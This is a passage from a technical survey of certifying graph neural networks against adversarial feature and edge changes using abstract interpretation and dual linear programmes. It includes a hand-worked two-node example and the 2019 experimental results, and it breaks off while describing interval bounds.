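# Certified robustness of graph neural networks via abstract interpretation

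## What is certified, and how abstract interpretation certifies it

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. The graph consists of nodes, the edges between them, and a row of numbers, called features, for each node. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, an edge joins two papers when one cites the other, and each paper's features might record which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains. GNNs predict the topics of papers, the functions of proteins in an interaction graph, or whether an account in a social network is fraudulent.

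GNNs are also easy to mislead. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, start from the finding that slight, deliberate changes to features or edges can make predictions completely wrong, and that an attacker need not touch the node whose prediction changes, because a GNN also uses that node's neighbours. Many proposed defences have held up in experiments until researchers found attacks that broke them. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, call this a cat-and-mouse game. A robustness certificate ends this cycle for one prediction and one kind of attack by proving that no change within a stated limit alters the prediction. Abstract interpretation, a theory first developed for checking programs, is one way to find such proofs.

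### Graph convolutional networks

Certificates cover two tasks. In node classification, the network takes a single large graph in which a few nodes are labelled and predicts the classes of the others. In graph classification, each input is a whole graph, such as a molecule, and the network assigns it one class, usually by summing or averaging the node vectors before a final linear layer. The 2019 certificates are for node classification, and each covers one node, called the target node.

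The standard architecture is the graph convolutional network (GCN). *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (Chen, Marussy and colleagues, 2024) splits each GCN layer into three steps.

The layer begins with a neighbour sum. Let d_u be the number of neighbours of node u plus one, because every node also counts as its own neighbour (it has a "self-loop"). The weight with which u takes in the vector of node v is

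Â_uv = 1 / √(d_u · d_v)

if an edge joins u and v or if u = v, and 0 otherwise. Together these weights make up the normalised adjacency matrix Â. A node with many neighbours takes only a small share from each of them. The layer then multiplies the result by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b; training sets both, and they are the same for every node. Finally the rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces each negative number by zero, so that ReLU(x) = max(0, x). If the rows of the matrix H^(l) are the vectors of all nodes at layer l, and H^(0) is the feature matrix X, the whole layer reads

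H^(l+1) = ReLU(Â H^(l) W^(l) + b^(l)).

The last layer omits the ReLU. It outputs one score per class for each node, and the node's predicted class is the one with the highest score.

W and b come from training, while Â comes from the graph. Editing a feature therefore changes the input to the first layer, whereas editing an edge changes Â, which appears in every layer.

Each neighbour sum also lets information travel one edge further, so in a two-layer network, a node's scores depend only on nodes at most two edges away. Zügner and Günnemann therefore extract the target's neighbourhood from the graph before certifying, which reduces both the computation and the set of changes that could matter.

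### Budgets, margins and the meaning of a certificate

The meaning of a certificate depends on the set of changes it covers. For image classifiers, that set is usually a small ball around the image, in which every pixel may change by at most some ε, often less than 0.1. Zügner and Günnemann point out that such a ball is useless for features that are either 0 or 1, because no feature can change when ε is below 1. They instead limit the number of flips (from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0), with a local budget q for the features of any single node and a global budget Q for the whole neighbourhood. The allowed inputs are all 0/1 matrices X′ that differ from the original matrix X in at most q entries per row and at most Q entries overall.

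This set is finite but very large. In a neighbourhood of 20 nodes with 1,000 features each, an attacker with a global budget of 10 flips and no local budget can choose among roughly 3 × 10^36 feature matrices. A flip budget is a rather crude model of an attacker because it treats every flip as equally difficult, and adding a common word to a document is surely easier than deleting its main technical term. However, it is simple to state and to optimise over.

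For edge changes, Bojchevski and Günnemann distinguish fixed edges, which the attacker cannot change, from fragile edges, which are node pairs whose edge the attacker may include or leave out. The attacker can only add edges if all existing edges are fixed and some absent ones are fragile, and can only delete edges if the fragile edges are exactly the existing ones. Without a budget, |F| fragile edges allow 2^|F| possible graphs. Here too, a global budget B limits the total number of additions and deletions, and a local budget b_v limits the number at node v.

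Next comes the quantity to bound. For a target node with predicted class y, and for any other class c, the margin is

m_c = score of y − score of c.

The worst-case margin is the smallest value that m_c takes over all allowed changes. If it is positive for every class c other than y, the prediction is robust, because y scores higher than every other class under every allowed change. If it is negative for some c, the change that attains it is an adversarial example. With K classes, each node therefore requires K − 1 separate minimisations.

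Solving these minimisations exactly takes too long on most real graphs (the hardness results are discussed with the exact verifiers), so most certifiers compute a lower bound on the true minimum. If this bound is positive, the true minimum is too, which proves that the prediction is robust. If the bound is negative, the prediction may still be robust, but the certifier has failed to prove it.

Chen and colleagues call a certifier sound if every node it marks as robust is robust, and complete if it marks every robust node. The share of nodes that a sound certifier marks is therefore a lower bound on the true share of robust nodes, and the share that a complete certifier marks is an upper bound. An exact verifier is both sound and complete. Completeness alone is not enough to make a certifier useful, since one that marked every node as robust would be complete but worthless. In practice, complete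 certifiers are built from attacks, which search for an adversarial example at each node and mark the node as robust if they find none. A certificate proves robustness only if the certifier is sound. When a sound certifier and an attack are run on the same nodes, the gap between their two shares consists of nodes that are neither proved robust nor successfully attacked.

These definitions let the attacker choose a separate set of changes for each target node. Chen and colleagues also describe a collective setting, in which the attacker changes the graph once and all predictions are made on that graph. A collective attacker can never do more damage than the node-by-node count indicates, and may do much less, because flips that overturn one prediction may not overturn another.

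These certificates assume that the attacker acts only after training. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, contrast such test-time attacks with poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates the training data. Their attacker may flip up to r_l training labels and add or delete up to r_s edges before the network trains. The difference is easy to overlook in node classification, where a network commonly trains on the same graph it later makes predictions on. Deleting an edge in that graph is poisoning if it happens before W and b are fixed, and a test-time attack if it happens afterwards. A test-time certificate treats W and b as constants, so it gives no guarantee if the attacker can influence training. Gosch and colleagues judge that certified robustness to poisoning remains largely underexplored, in contrast to the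 test-time case.

### Computing with sets in place of numbers

*Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) introduced the method of that name to establish what holds for every possible run of a computer program without running it on every input. The method executes the program on descriptions of values instead of specific values. For example, an analysis that keeps only the sign of each number can conclude that a negative number times a positive one is negative. It cannot determine the sign of their sum, so it records "any sign". The analysis loses detail but covers infinitely many runs at once.

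Much of the 1977 theory concerns loops, where the analysis has to find a description that stays valid however many times the loop repeats. The GNNs described above have a fixed number of layers and no loops, so a simpler method is enough.

The concrete set S consists of all inputs that the attacker can produce. An abstract domain is a family of simple sets, such as boxes, that a computer can store with a few numbers. An abstraction function α maps S to an element a of the domain, and a concretisation function γ maps a to the set of points it represents. The only requirement is that this set covers S, so S ⊆ γ(a). It may also contain points that the attacker cannot produce, which are called spurious.

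Each step f of the network then needs an abstract transformer f#, a rule that takes an enclosing set before the step to an enclosing set after it. The transformer is sound if, for every element a of the domain,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

In words, applying f to every point that a represents never leads outside the set that f#(a) represents. Soundness of the whole network follows from soundness of the steps. For a step f₁ followed by a step f₂,

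f₂(f₁(γ(a))) ⊆ f₂(γ(f₁#(a))) ⊆ γ(f₂#(f₁#(a))).

The left inclusion holds because f₁# is sound and enlarging the set of inputs to f₂ never removes outputs. The right inclusion follows from the soundness of f₂#, applied to f₁#(a). Repeating the argument for each further step gives an element that encloses all scores the attacker can cause. Chen and colleagues state this as a theorem for GCNs, where three operations need transformers: the neighbour sum, the linear step and the ReLU. Proving that each of these transformers is sound is therefore enough to build a sound certifier for a network of any depth.

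The certifier checks the smallest margin inside the final enclosing set. If it is positive, the prediction is robust. Otherwise, either a real adversarial example exists or only spurious points have a negative margin, and the analysis cannot distinguish these cases. Program analysts call the second case a false alarm. Patrick Cousot's online introduction *Abstract Interpretation* explains that false alarms are unavoidable for programs in general, because undecidability rules out any complete tool. They are avoidable for a GNN with a finite set of allowed inputs, because trying every input always gives the right answer. The only drawback is the time this takes.

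Combining sound steps always gives a sound analysis, but combining steps that are each as precise as possible can still give an imprecise one. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and y = x, so x − y is always 0. An analysis that stores only a range for each variable finds the exact range for y, which is also 0 to 1. It then finds that x − y lies between −1 and 1, the tightest range it can derive from those two ranges alone, because it has not kept the fact that x and y are equal.

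How much of such information to keep is the main choice in designing an abstract domain. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, compare three domains on a single picture in the plane. The concrete set consists of four points (x₁, x₂):

(0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2).

The smallest box around them is 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3. It contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, five of them spurious. Boxes make up the interval domain, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for each variable but no relationships between variables.

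A zonotope describes the variables through shared error terms. Here

x₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ and x₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃,

where each ε ranges from −1 to 1. The term ε₁ occurs in both lines and ties the variables together: x₁ can reach its top value of 2 only if ε₁ = 1, and then x₂ cannot fall below 2. This shape has six sides and contains seven whole-number points.

A polyhedron is the set of solutions to a list of linear inequalities. The polyhedron defined by x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + 1, x₂ ≤ 4 − x₁, x₂ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ x₁ contains the four points and only one spurious whole-number point, (1, 2).

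The next step is linear, with y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = x₂, and we want to prove that y₁ ≥ −2. The claim is true for the four actual points, where the smallest y₁ is −1. The box only gives y₁ ≥ 2·0 − 3 = −3, so the proof fails. This is because the box includes the corner (0, 3), which combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂, although no actual point does so. Substituting the zonotope's formulas gives y₁ = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, whose minimum is −2, which is enough to prove the claim. The polyhedron contains the inequality x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + 1, which is equivalent to y₁ ≥ −1, the exact bound.

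The greater precision takes more time and memory. Gehr and colleagues note that box transformers run far faster than those for polyhedra. Zonotopes and polyhedra, both relational domains, represent linear steps exactly and first lose precision at the ReLU. The ReLU bends a zonotope that extends to both sides of zero, and the bent shape is not a zonotope. AI2, the analyser that Gehr and colleagues built, cuts the zonotope at zero, treats the two parts separately and encloses the results in a new zonotope. Both the cutting and the joining can add spurious points.

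### From image classifiers to graphs

AI2 applied abstract interpretation to neural networks of realistic size. In one test, 84 pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit could each brighten independently, which allows more than 10^1154 possible pictures with 64-bit pixel values. A single pass of the analysis showed that the network classified all of them as the same digit. Gehr and colleagues proved robustness properties for convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons, and they could prove substantially more properties with zonotopes than with boxes.

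General polyhedra were impractical for large networks because the number of inequalities can grow exponentially from layer to layer. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) proposed a compromise called DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. It gives each neuron exactly one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, and also stores a numerical range. DeepPoly accounts for rounding, since a proof about real numbers may not hold for the rounded arithmetic that a network performs. According to the same paper, two earlier verification methods did not account for rounding and were in that sense unsound.

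In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) have since run DeepPoly on an image network with 13.6 million neurons. In their tests, no earlier implementation of DeepPoly could finish on a network with more than about 968,000. The new implementation handles larger networks by computing in advance whatever depends only on the architecture, which leaves the bounds unchanged.

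GCNs for node classification often have only two or three layers. These shallow networks are hard to certify because of their inputs and how the network combines them, and seldom because of the number of neurons.

The usual abstract shapes, such as boxes, represent binary features poorly. For an image, a box lets each pixel move by ε, and the attacker could produce nearly every input in it. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation Based Robustness Certification for Graph Convolutional Networks*, observe that this approach fails for binary features. Any feature might flip, so every feature's range runs from 0 to 1, and the box contains every possible input. A flip budget limits all features jointly (no more than Q of them may change), and a box cannot express this because it bounds each feature separately. Certifiers get round this by starting the abstraction after the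 first layer, as Liu and colleagues do, or by carrying the budget along as a separate constraint.

Neighbours add to the problem. An attacker on an image classifier alters only the image being classified, but an attacker on a GCN can spend the budget on the target or on any node in its neighbourhood, and the certifier has to allow for every way of dividing it up. Chen and colleagues warn that simply including all neighbours in the computation makes it much slower. It also reduces precision. After one layer, a single feature of node v has entered the vectors of v and all its neighbours, and the next neighbour sum combines several of those vectors. A domain that stores a separate range for each vector does not record that they depend on the same feature, just as in the case of x − y. It may then combine a value that requires the feature to be 1 with a value that requires it to be 0.

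Neither problem changes the neighbour sum. As long as the edges are fixed, Â is a matrix of known constants, so the sum is a linear step, which zonotopes and polyhedra handle exactly. If the features are also continuous, general-purpose methods can be applied fairly directly. The verification tool NNV3 (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) handles GCNs this way. It encloses uncertain node and edge features in a set with linear constraints, and one of its applications is to networks that predict voltages in a power grid.

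This convenience disappears when edges can change. The entries of Â become unknowns, and the neighbour sum multiplies them by features or hidden values that may also be unknown, in which case their product is not linear. One edge also affects many weights, because the formula for Â_uv contains the degrees of both nodes. Suppose that u and v are neighbours only of each other, so that d_u = d_v = 2 and every weight is 0.5. Linking a third, isolated node w to u raises d_u to 3. The weight between u and v then falls to 1/√6, about 0.41, even though the edge between them is unchanged, and the weight of u on itself falls to 1/3.

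### A network small enough to check by hand

A graph with two nodes is enough to make these difficulties concrete. Nodes u and v share an edge, so all four weights in Â are 0.5. Each node has three binary features, and both rows read (1, 1, 0). The network has two hidden units:

- unit 1 has weights (1, 1, 0) and bias 0;
- unit 2 has weights (1, 0, 1) and bias −1.25.

After the ReLU, a second neighbour sum averages the hidden values of u and v. Call the results at u h₁ and h₂. The score of class A is h₁ and the score of class B is h₂ + 1.3, which makes the margin of A over B

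m = h₁ − h₂ − 1.3.

Without any change, the first neighbour sum gives (1, 1, 0) at both nodes. Unit 1 computes 1 + 1 = 2. Unit 2 computes 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the ReLU turns into 0. Both nodes have the same hidden values, so the second sum leaves them as they are. The margin is 2 − 0 − 1.3 = 0.7, so the network predicts class A for u.

The attacker can flip one feature anywhere (Q = 1), which gives six possible flips. Because u and v enter each sum with the same weight, a flip at v has the same effect on the prediction for u as the same flip at u, so only three of the six cases are distinct.

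| Flip, at u or at v | First neighbour sum | h₁ | Unit 2 before ReLU | h₂ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.7 |
| feature 1, from 1 to 0 | (0.5, 1, 0) | 1.5 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.2 |
| feature 2, from 1 to 0 | (1, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |
| feature 3, from 0 to 1 | (1, 1, 0.5) | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The worst-case margin is 0.2, which is positive, so the prediction is robust to any single flip. A perfect certifier would compute exactly this margin.

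Chen and colleagues illustrate their method on a similar pair of nodes, but every ReLU in their example receives only positive inputs and so leaves them unchanged. In the example here, the input to unit 2 is negative in most rows of the table and positive when feature 3 flips, so a certifier that has to cover all rows at once cannot treat that unit's ReLU as a straight line.

A second flip can change the prediction, even under a local budget of one flip per node. If the attacker sets feature 1 to 0 at both nodes, unit 1 falls to 1, unit 2 stays at 0, and the margin is −0.3.

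Deleting an edge can increase the effect of a feature flip. If the attacker deletes only the edge between u and v, each node is left with itself as its only neighbour, at weight 1. The two nodes have identical features, so the sums do not change and the margin stays at 0.7. But if the attacker also sets feature 1 of u to 0, the sum at u becomes (0, 1, 0), because v no longer contributes half of it. Unit 1 falls to 1 and the margin falls to −0.3. Neither the deletion nor any single flip changes the prediction on its own, but this pair of changes does. Separate certificates for features and edges could therefore both be correct without covering an attacker who can change both.

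The example also shows how a box around binary features loses precision. With one flip allowed, the attacker can produce seven feature matrices, counting the original. Each of the six entries is 0 in some of these matrices and 1 in others, so the smallest box around them lets every entry range from 0 to 1 and contains all 64 binary matrices. The smallest margin in that box is −1.3, which occurs when every feature is 0. Reaching that matrix would take four flips, because the original has four ones. An analysis that starts from this box therefore cannot certify the prediction, even if its later steps are exact.

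## The first certificate for node features: a dual linear programme (2019)

Zügner and Günnemann published the first robustness certificate for GCNs, and later researchers have compared their own feature certificates with it. The method bounds the worst-case margin with a linear programme, which minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Wong and Kolter (2017) had developed the approach for image classifiers in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. Zügner and Günnemann had to add the neighbour sum and the flip budgets. Their certificate covers only feature changes; they published a separate one for edge changes in 2020.

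### Turning the worst case into a linear programme

The certifier first reduces the graph to the target node's neighbourhood, keeping fewer nodes at each successive layer. For a GCN with one hidden layer, it keeps the features of all nodes within two edges of the target, the hidden vectors of those within one edge, and the scores of the target alone.

The binary features and the ReLUs still make the minimisation hard, so the method relaxes both. A feature may now take any value from 0 to 1, and the budgets limit the sum of absolute differences from the original matrix to at most q in any row and at most Q overall. For a binary matrix this sum is the number of flips, so the relaxed set still contains every attack that the original budgets allow. It also contains fractional attacks, such as half a flip at each of two features. However, it is far smaller than the box in the two-node example,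 because the overall budget constrains all the features jointly.

For the ReLUs, suppose that the input z of a hidden unit always lies between a lower bound r and an upper bound s. If r ≥ 0, the output h equals z. If s ≤ 0, the output is 0. Neither case needs an approximation. Only if r < 0 < s is the unit undecided, and the method then replaces h = max(0, z) with three inequalities:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ s(z − r)/(s − r).

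In a plot of h against z, these enclose a triangle. Its two lower sides are the ReLU itself, and its upper side is the straight line joining the ReLU's values at r and s. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU between r and s. For a given z, h can now take any value inside the triangle, including values that the real network never produces. The minimum can therefore be below the true worst-case margin but never above it.

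### Where the pre-activation bounds come from

A wider range between r and s raises the triangle's upper side and so loosens the relaxation. In the first hidden layer, Zügner and Günnemann compute these bounds directly from the binary features. The input to unit j at node m is a weighted sum of features, in which feature d of neighbour n has weight Â_mn · W_dj. A flip from 0 to 1 adds this weight and a flip from 1 to 0 subtracts it. For the upper bound, the certifier takes the q flips at each neighbour that raise the sum most, selects the Q largest gains among them, and adds these to the unperturbed value. The lower bound works the same way with flips that reduce the sum. Both bounds are exact, because the chosen flips are themselves an allowed attack.

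Each range is exact only for its own unit. The flips that push one unit to its maximum may push another to its minimum, and separate ranges do not include this dependence.

For deeper layers, the method uses plain interval arithmetic. It computes the upper bound of a sum from the upper bounds of inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of inputs with negative weights. Wong and Kolter's more precise procedure bounds each hidden unit by running the whole certificate once for that unit. Zügner and Günnemann left adapting it to graphs for later work, and their experiments did not need it because their networks had a single hidden layer.

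In the two-node example with one flip allowed, unit 1 has an unperturbed input of 2. No flip raises it, and losing feature 1 or feature 2 at either node lowers it by 0.5, so its range is 1.5 to 2 and its ReLU drops out. Unit 2 starts at −0.25. Feature 3 can raise it to 0.25 and feature 1 can lower it to −0.75, so it is undecided, and the upper side of its triangle is

h ≤ 0.25z + 0.1875.

When the attacker removes feature 2, the input of unit 2 stays at −0.25 and its real output is 0, but the triangle allows an output of 0.125. The margin in the linear programme is then 1.5 − 0.125 − 1.3 = 0.075, which is the programme's minimum. The true worst-case margin is 0.2, so the relaxation underestimates it by 0.125, but the certificate still holds because the minimum is positive.

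### The dual as a backward pass

A linear-programming solver could find this minimum, but it would need variables for every hidden unit at every node nearby, and a new run for every target and every rival class. Using the programme's dual, whose variables are multipliers for the original constraints, avoids this. Multiplying valid inequalities by suitable numbers and adding them up gives another valid inequality, here a lower bound on the margin. Every permitted ("feasible") choice of multipliers therefore gives a correct bound, so a poor choice can make the certifier miss a proof but cannot produce a false one. The best choice gives the tightest bound.

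For a GCN, one can carry out this adding-up by starting at the margin and working back to the features. The margin is a weighted sum of hidden outputs. If an undecided unit has a negative weight, a large output hurts the margin, so the certifier replaces h with the upper side of the triangle. If the weight is positive, a small output hurts, and the certifier uses the inequality

h ≥ ωz, for some slope ω between 0 and 1.

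This holds for every such slope because h = z ≥ ωz when z is positive, and h = 0 ≥ ωz when z is negative. Each replacement can therefore only lower the expression. The certifier then writes every z in terms of the previous layer by multiplying by the transposes of W and Â, and repeats the procedure until only features are left.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, goes through the same matrices in the same order as the dual. At each ReLU it multiplies by 0 if the unit is off and by 1 if it is on. The dual does the same for decided units but multiplies by a slope between 0 and 1 for undecided ones, so Wong and Kolter describe it as a slightly modified backward pass. In the graph version, the pass also runs through the neighbour sums, so it spreads from the target node to the nodes around it.

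The result is a linear lower bound on the margin, with one coefficient per feature per node. The certifier uses each coefficient to compute Δ, the amount by which flipping that feature would reduce the bound (zero if the flip would raise it). To account for the budgets, it takes the q largest values of Δ at each node, keeps the Q largest of these, and subtracts them from the bound's unperturbed value. The formal dual has one multiplier per node for q and a single multiplier for Q. Zügner and Günnemann proved that this selection gives the best values of these multipliers for any choice of slopes.

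In the example, the backward pass gives

margin ≥ −1.175 + 0.375x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.125x₃ + (the same three terms for the other node).

For the original features, the right-hand side is 0.575. The values of Δ are 0.375, 0.5 and 0.125 at each node. One flip can remove at most 0.5, which leaves 0.075, equal to the minimum of the linear programme.

Only the slopes ω remain free. Gradient ascent can optimise them, or the certifier can simply set every slope to s/(s − r), the slope of the upper side. With this default, certifying a node takes roughly as much computation as evaluating the cut-down network once per class.

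### Does relaxing the features cost anything?

With fixed slopes, fractional attacks cannot lower the bound further than whole flips, because the bound is linear in the features and whole flips minimise a linear function within these budgets. Zügner and Günnemann state a stronger theorem, that the linear programme with triangles also has the same minimum whether the features are binary or continuous.

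A counterexample shows that this stronger claim can fail. Suppose an isolated node has a single binary feature x, two hidden units ReLU(x − ½) and ReLU(½ − x), and a margin equal to the sum of their outputs minus ¼. Whether x is 0 or 1, one unit outputs ½ and the other 0, so the margin is ¼. Both triangles shrink to a point at those two values of x, so the programme with binary features also returns ¼. If x may be ½, both units can output 0, and the minimum drops to −¼. The error does not affect soundness, because a larger set of attacks can only lower the bound, but relaxing the features can be the reason a robust node is not certified.

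### A candidate attack from the same calculation

The flips that the certifier selected while computing the bound are also a good guess at a harmful attack. The method applies them to the original features and runs the original network. If any margin is negative, the node is not robust. Each node is therefore certified as robust, proven not robust or, if the bound is not positive and the attack fails, left undecided.

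Allowing two flips in the two-node example makes it possible to refute robustness. The range of unit 2 widens to between −1.25 and 0.75, and the bound falls to −0.675. The largest values of Δ are for feature 2 at both nodes. Removing that feature from both nodes in the real network gives a margin of −0.3, which is above the bound but still negative, so the prediction changes.

### What the certificates showed in 2019

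Zügner and Günnemann tested GCNs with one hidden layer of 32 units on three citation networks. Cora-ML has 2,995 nodes with 2,879 features each, Citeseer has 3,312 nodes with 3,703 features, and PubMed has 19,717 nodes with 500 features. They trained the GCNs on the labels of 10% of the nodes. They set the local budget q to 1% of the number of features, or about 29, 37 and 5 flips respectively, and varied the global budget Q. Most of the reported figures are for Q = 12, where the local budget has no effect on Cora-ML or Citeseer because it exceeds the global one.

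After standard training, the method certified 54% of nodes on Cora-ML, 17% on Citeseer and 15% on PubMed at Q = 12. It proved about a quarter of the nodes on Cora-ML and two thirds on Citeseer non-robust, so most of the uncertified nodes on Citeseer were vulnerable to a change of 12 words across a whole neighbourhood of papers. The undecided share never exceeded 30% on any dataset at any budget.

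Robustness also depended on a node's neighbourhood. On Cora-ML, almost all nodes that the method could certify at budgets of 50 or more had neighbourhoods in which at least 80% of nodes received the same predicted class. Nodes with a medium number of neighbours were the most robust. Zügner and Günnemann suggest that a large neighbourhood gives the attacker more nodes to attack, while in a small one each node has more influence.

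The default slopes performed almost as well as optimised slopes on two of the datasets, reducing the average largest budget that the method could certify by 0.54 flips on Cora-ML and 0.18 on Citeseer. The paper calls the difference negligible and uses the default in all later experiments. On PubMed the reduction was 2.3 flips, which is hard to call negligible when the average there, after standard training, was only 5.8.

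### Training for a better certificate

The bound is differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so training can raise it directly. Let g_k be the certified lower bound on the margin of the correct class over class k. The *robust cross-entropy* loss, which Wong and Kolter had introduced, is the usual classification loss with these bounds in place of the actual margins:

log(1 + Σ_k exp(−g_k)).

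Since no allowed attack can push a margin below g_k, this is an upper bound on the loss that any attacker could cause. It always rewards a larger g_k, however, even for a node that is already safe, and Zügner and Günnemann worried that this would make networks overconfident. Their alternative, the *robust hinge loss*, stops at a chosen margin M:

Σ_k max(0, M − g_k).

The robust hinge loss is zero once the node is certified with a margin of at least M. The training objective adds this loss to the ordinary cross-entropy on the unperturbed graph, which trains the model to classify accurately.

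The hinge loss also uses unlabelled nodes. The network's own prediction replaces the missing label, and because that prediction may be wrong, the margin M is smaller. M was log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, for labelled nodes and log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4, for unlabelled ones, which correspond to worst-case probabilities of 90% and 60%. Training ran on the labelled nodes until it converged and then on all nodes.

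The table gives the results of training for Q = 12, averaged over five random splits of the data.

| Dataset | Training loss | Certified at Q = 12 | Average largest certified Q | Accuracy, labelled | Accuracy, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | standard | 17% | 6.8 | 100% | 67% |
| Citeseer | robust cross-entropy | 58% | 18.6 | 99% | 69% |
| Citeseer | robust hinge, labelled nodes | 54% | 15.5 | 99% | 68% |
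| Citeseer | robust hinge, all nodes | 76% | 18.5 | 99% | 68% |
| Cora-ML | standard | 54% | 16.4 | 100% | 83% |
| Cora-ML | robust cross-entropy | 77% | 38.6 | 100% | 83% |
| Cora-ML | robust hinge, labelled nodes | 74% | 32.5 | 100% | 83% |
| Cora-ML | robust hinge, all nodes | 91% | 35.6 | 100% | 83% |
| PubMed | standard | 15% | 5.8 | 99% | 86% |
| PubMed | robust cross-entropy | 62% | 50.7 | 88% | 84% |
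| PubMed | robust hinge, labelled nodes | 62% | 48.6 | 90% | 85% |
| PubMed | robust hinge, all nodes | 63% | 47.6 | 90% | 86% |

Robust training more than quadrupled the certified share on Citeseer and PubMed, and accuracy on unlabelled nodes hardly changed. Since a certified node cannot be refuted, hinge training on all nodes reduced the refuted share from a quarter to at most 9% on Cora-ML, and from two thirds to at most 24% on Citeseer. Zügner and Günnemann write of the Citeseer model that an attack within this budget "cannot do any harm", but this is too strong because 24% of its nodes have no certificate.

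Hinge training on all nodes certifies the most nodes at the budget it was trained for, while robust cross-entropy has the highest average certified budget on all three datasets. This is roughly what one would expect, since cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger margins after a node is safe. Training for larger budgets was also possible. On Citeseer, raising Q from 12 to 48 lowered accuracy from 99% to 87% on labelled nodes, but only from 68% to 66% on unlabelled nodes.

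### The same bound from propagated sets

This method is closely related to the analyses that push sets through a network, although it is not described in terms of abstract domains. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) puts both kinds of method into one framework. DeepPoly performs the same calculation as above, substituting a lower and an upper line for each ReLU backwards through the layers. When the two lines are parallel, as they are with the default slope s/(s − r), the enclosing shape is a zonotope. DeepPoly does not require parallel lines and obtains better bounds than the zonotope analyser DeepZ. The optimisation view also makes it possible to tune the slopes for one particular margin and to include the flip budget as a constraint on the features, whereas a box would lose the budget.

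Salman and colleagues proved that neither approach can give a tighter bound than the linear programme with the tightest relaxation of each separate activation, which for a ReLU is the triangle. They then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve such programmes for image classifiers. The results were only slightly better than Wong and Kolter's quick dual bounds, and the smallest perturbations that attacks could find were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest that the programmes could rule out. The proof covers only methods that relax each activation as a function of its own input alone, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes this limit with a tighter relaxation that still treats one neuron at a time.

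Later certifiers for GCNs used abstract interpretation directly. Liu and colleagues used it to make certification scale better, and Chen and colleagues to get tighter bounds in less time.

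## Intervals that start at the first hidden layer (2020)

Liu and colleagues wanted to certify GCNs faster than the dual linear programme can. That method works backwards from one margin at one target node, and repeats the calculation for every node and every rival class. They instead push a lower and an upper bound for each hidden unit forwards through the network, for all nodes at once. The 2019 certifier already computes bounds of this kind, but uses them only as pre-activation bounds for its triangle relaxations. Liu and colleagues dropped the relaxations and carried the bounds through to the final scores, which made the certifier much faster but much less precise.

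The most important of the few design choices in an interval analysis is the abstraction layer, where a box first replaces the set of perturbed inputs. Liu and colleagues place it after the first layer's weighted sums. They also use a single budget, q, for the total number of flips at the target and its neighbours, which is equivalent to setting both the local and global budgets of the dual method to q. From here on, q has this meaning.

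### Why a box at the input fails

In a box around binary features, each feature ranges from 0 to 1 whatever the budget, so the box for a single flip is the same as the box for an attacker with no limit. A local budget does not help, because even one flip per node lets the attacker change any feature.

More careful analysis in later layers cannot fix this. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) explains why for image classifiers under attacks that change a few pixels (ℓ₀ counts the changed entries). If any pixel may be among those changed, the box is the whole input space, and no useful classifier assigns one class to all of it. In a citation network, the box contains every possible choice of words for the target paper and all the papers around it. Unless the graph neural network would predict the same topic whatever words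 those papers contained, some point in the box has a negative margin, and even an exact analysis of the box would find it.

The same difficulty had come up a year earlier in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), which aimed to certify text classifiers' predictions against a few typos or synonyms. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues noted that a box around the altered sentences would also contain sentences in which every symbol had changed at once. They too took their first intervals from the output of the first layer.

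### Bounding the first layer directly

The input z to a first-layer unit at node v is a weighted sum of the features of v and its neighbours. If w_i is the unit's weight for feature i, flipping that feature at node n changes z by

δ = +Â_vn · w_i if the feature was 0, and δ = −Â_vn · w_i if it was 1.

Because z is linear, these changes simply add up, and sorting them gives the range of z:

z + (sum of the q smallest δ) ≤ perturbed z ≤ z + (sum of the q largest δ).

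Zügner and Günnemann had already used this top-q bound for the first layer, and it is exact for each unit separately. Liu and colleagues leave out the bias, which shifts both ends of the interval equally. Chen and colleagues later restated the method with a bias and with separate local and global budgets.

The formula needs one correction if the attacker may make fewer than q flips. In the two-node example, unit 1 has weights (1, 1, 0) and an unperturbed input of 2. Its six possible changes are −0.5 four times and 0 twice. With q = 3, the three largest changes add up to −0.5, which puts the upper bound at 1.5, below the unperturbed input. Zügner and Günnemann avoid this problem by counting a change as zero if it goes in the wrong direction. With thousands of features and weights of both signs, a unit will rarely have fewer than q changes in either direction, so the error probably has little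 effect on measured results.

Liu and colleagues also propose a cheaper bound, which replaces the sum of the q most extreme changes with q times the single most extreme one:

z + q · δ_min ≤ perturbed z ≤ z + q · δ_max.

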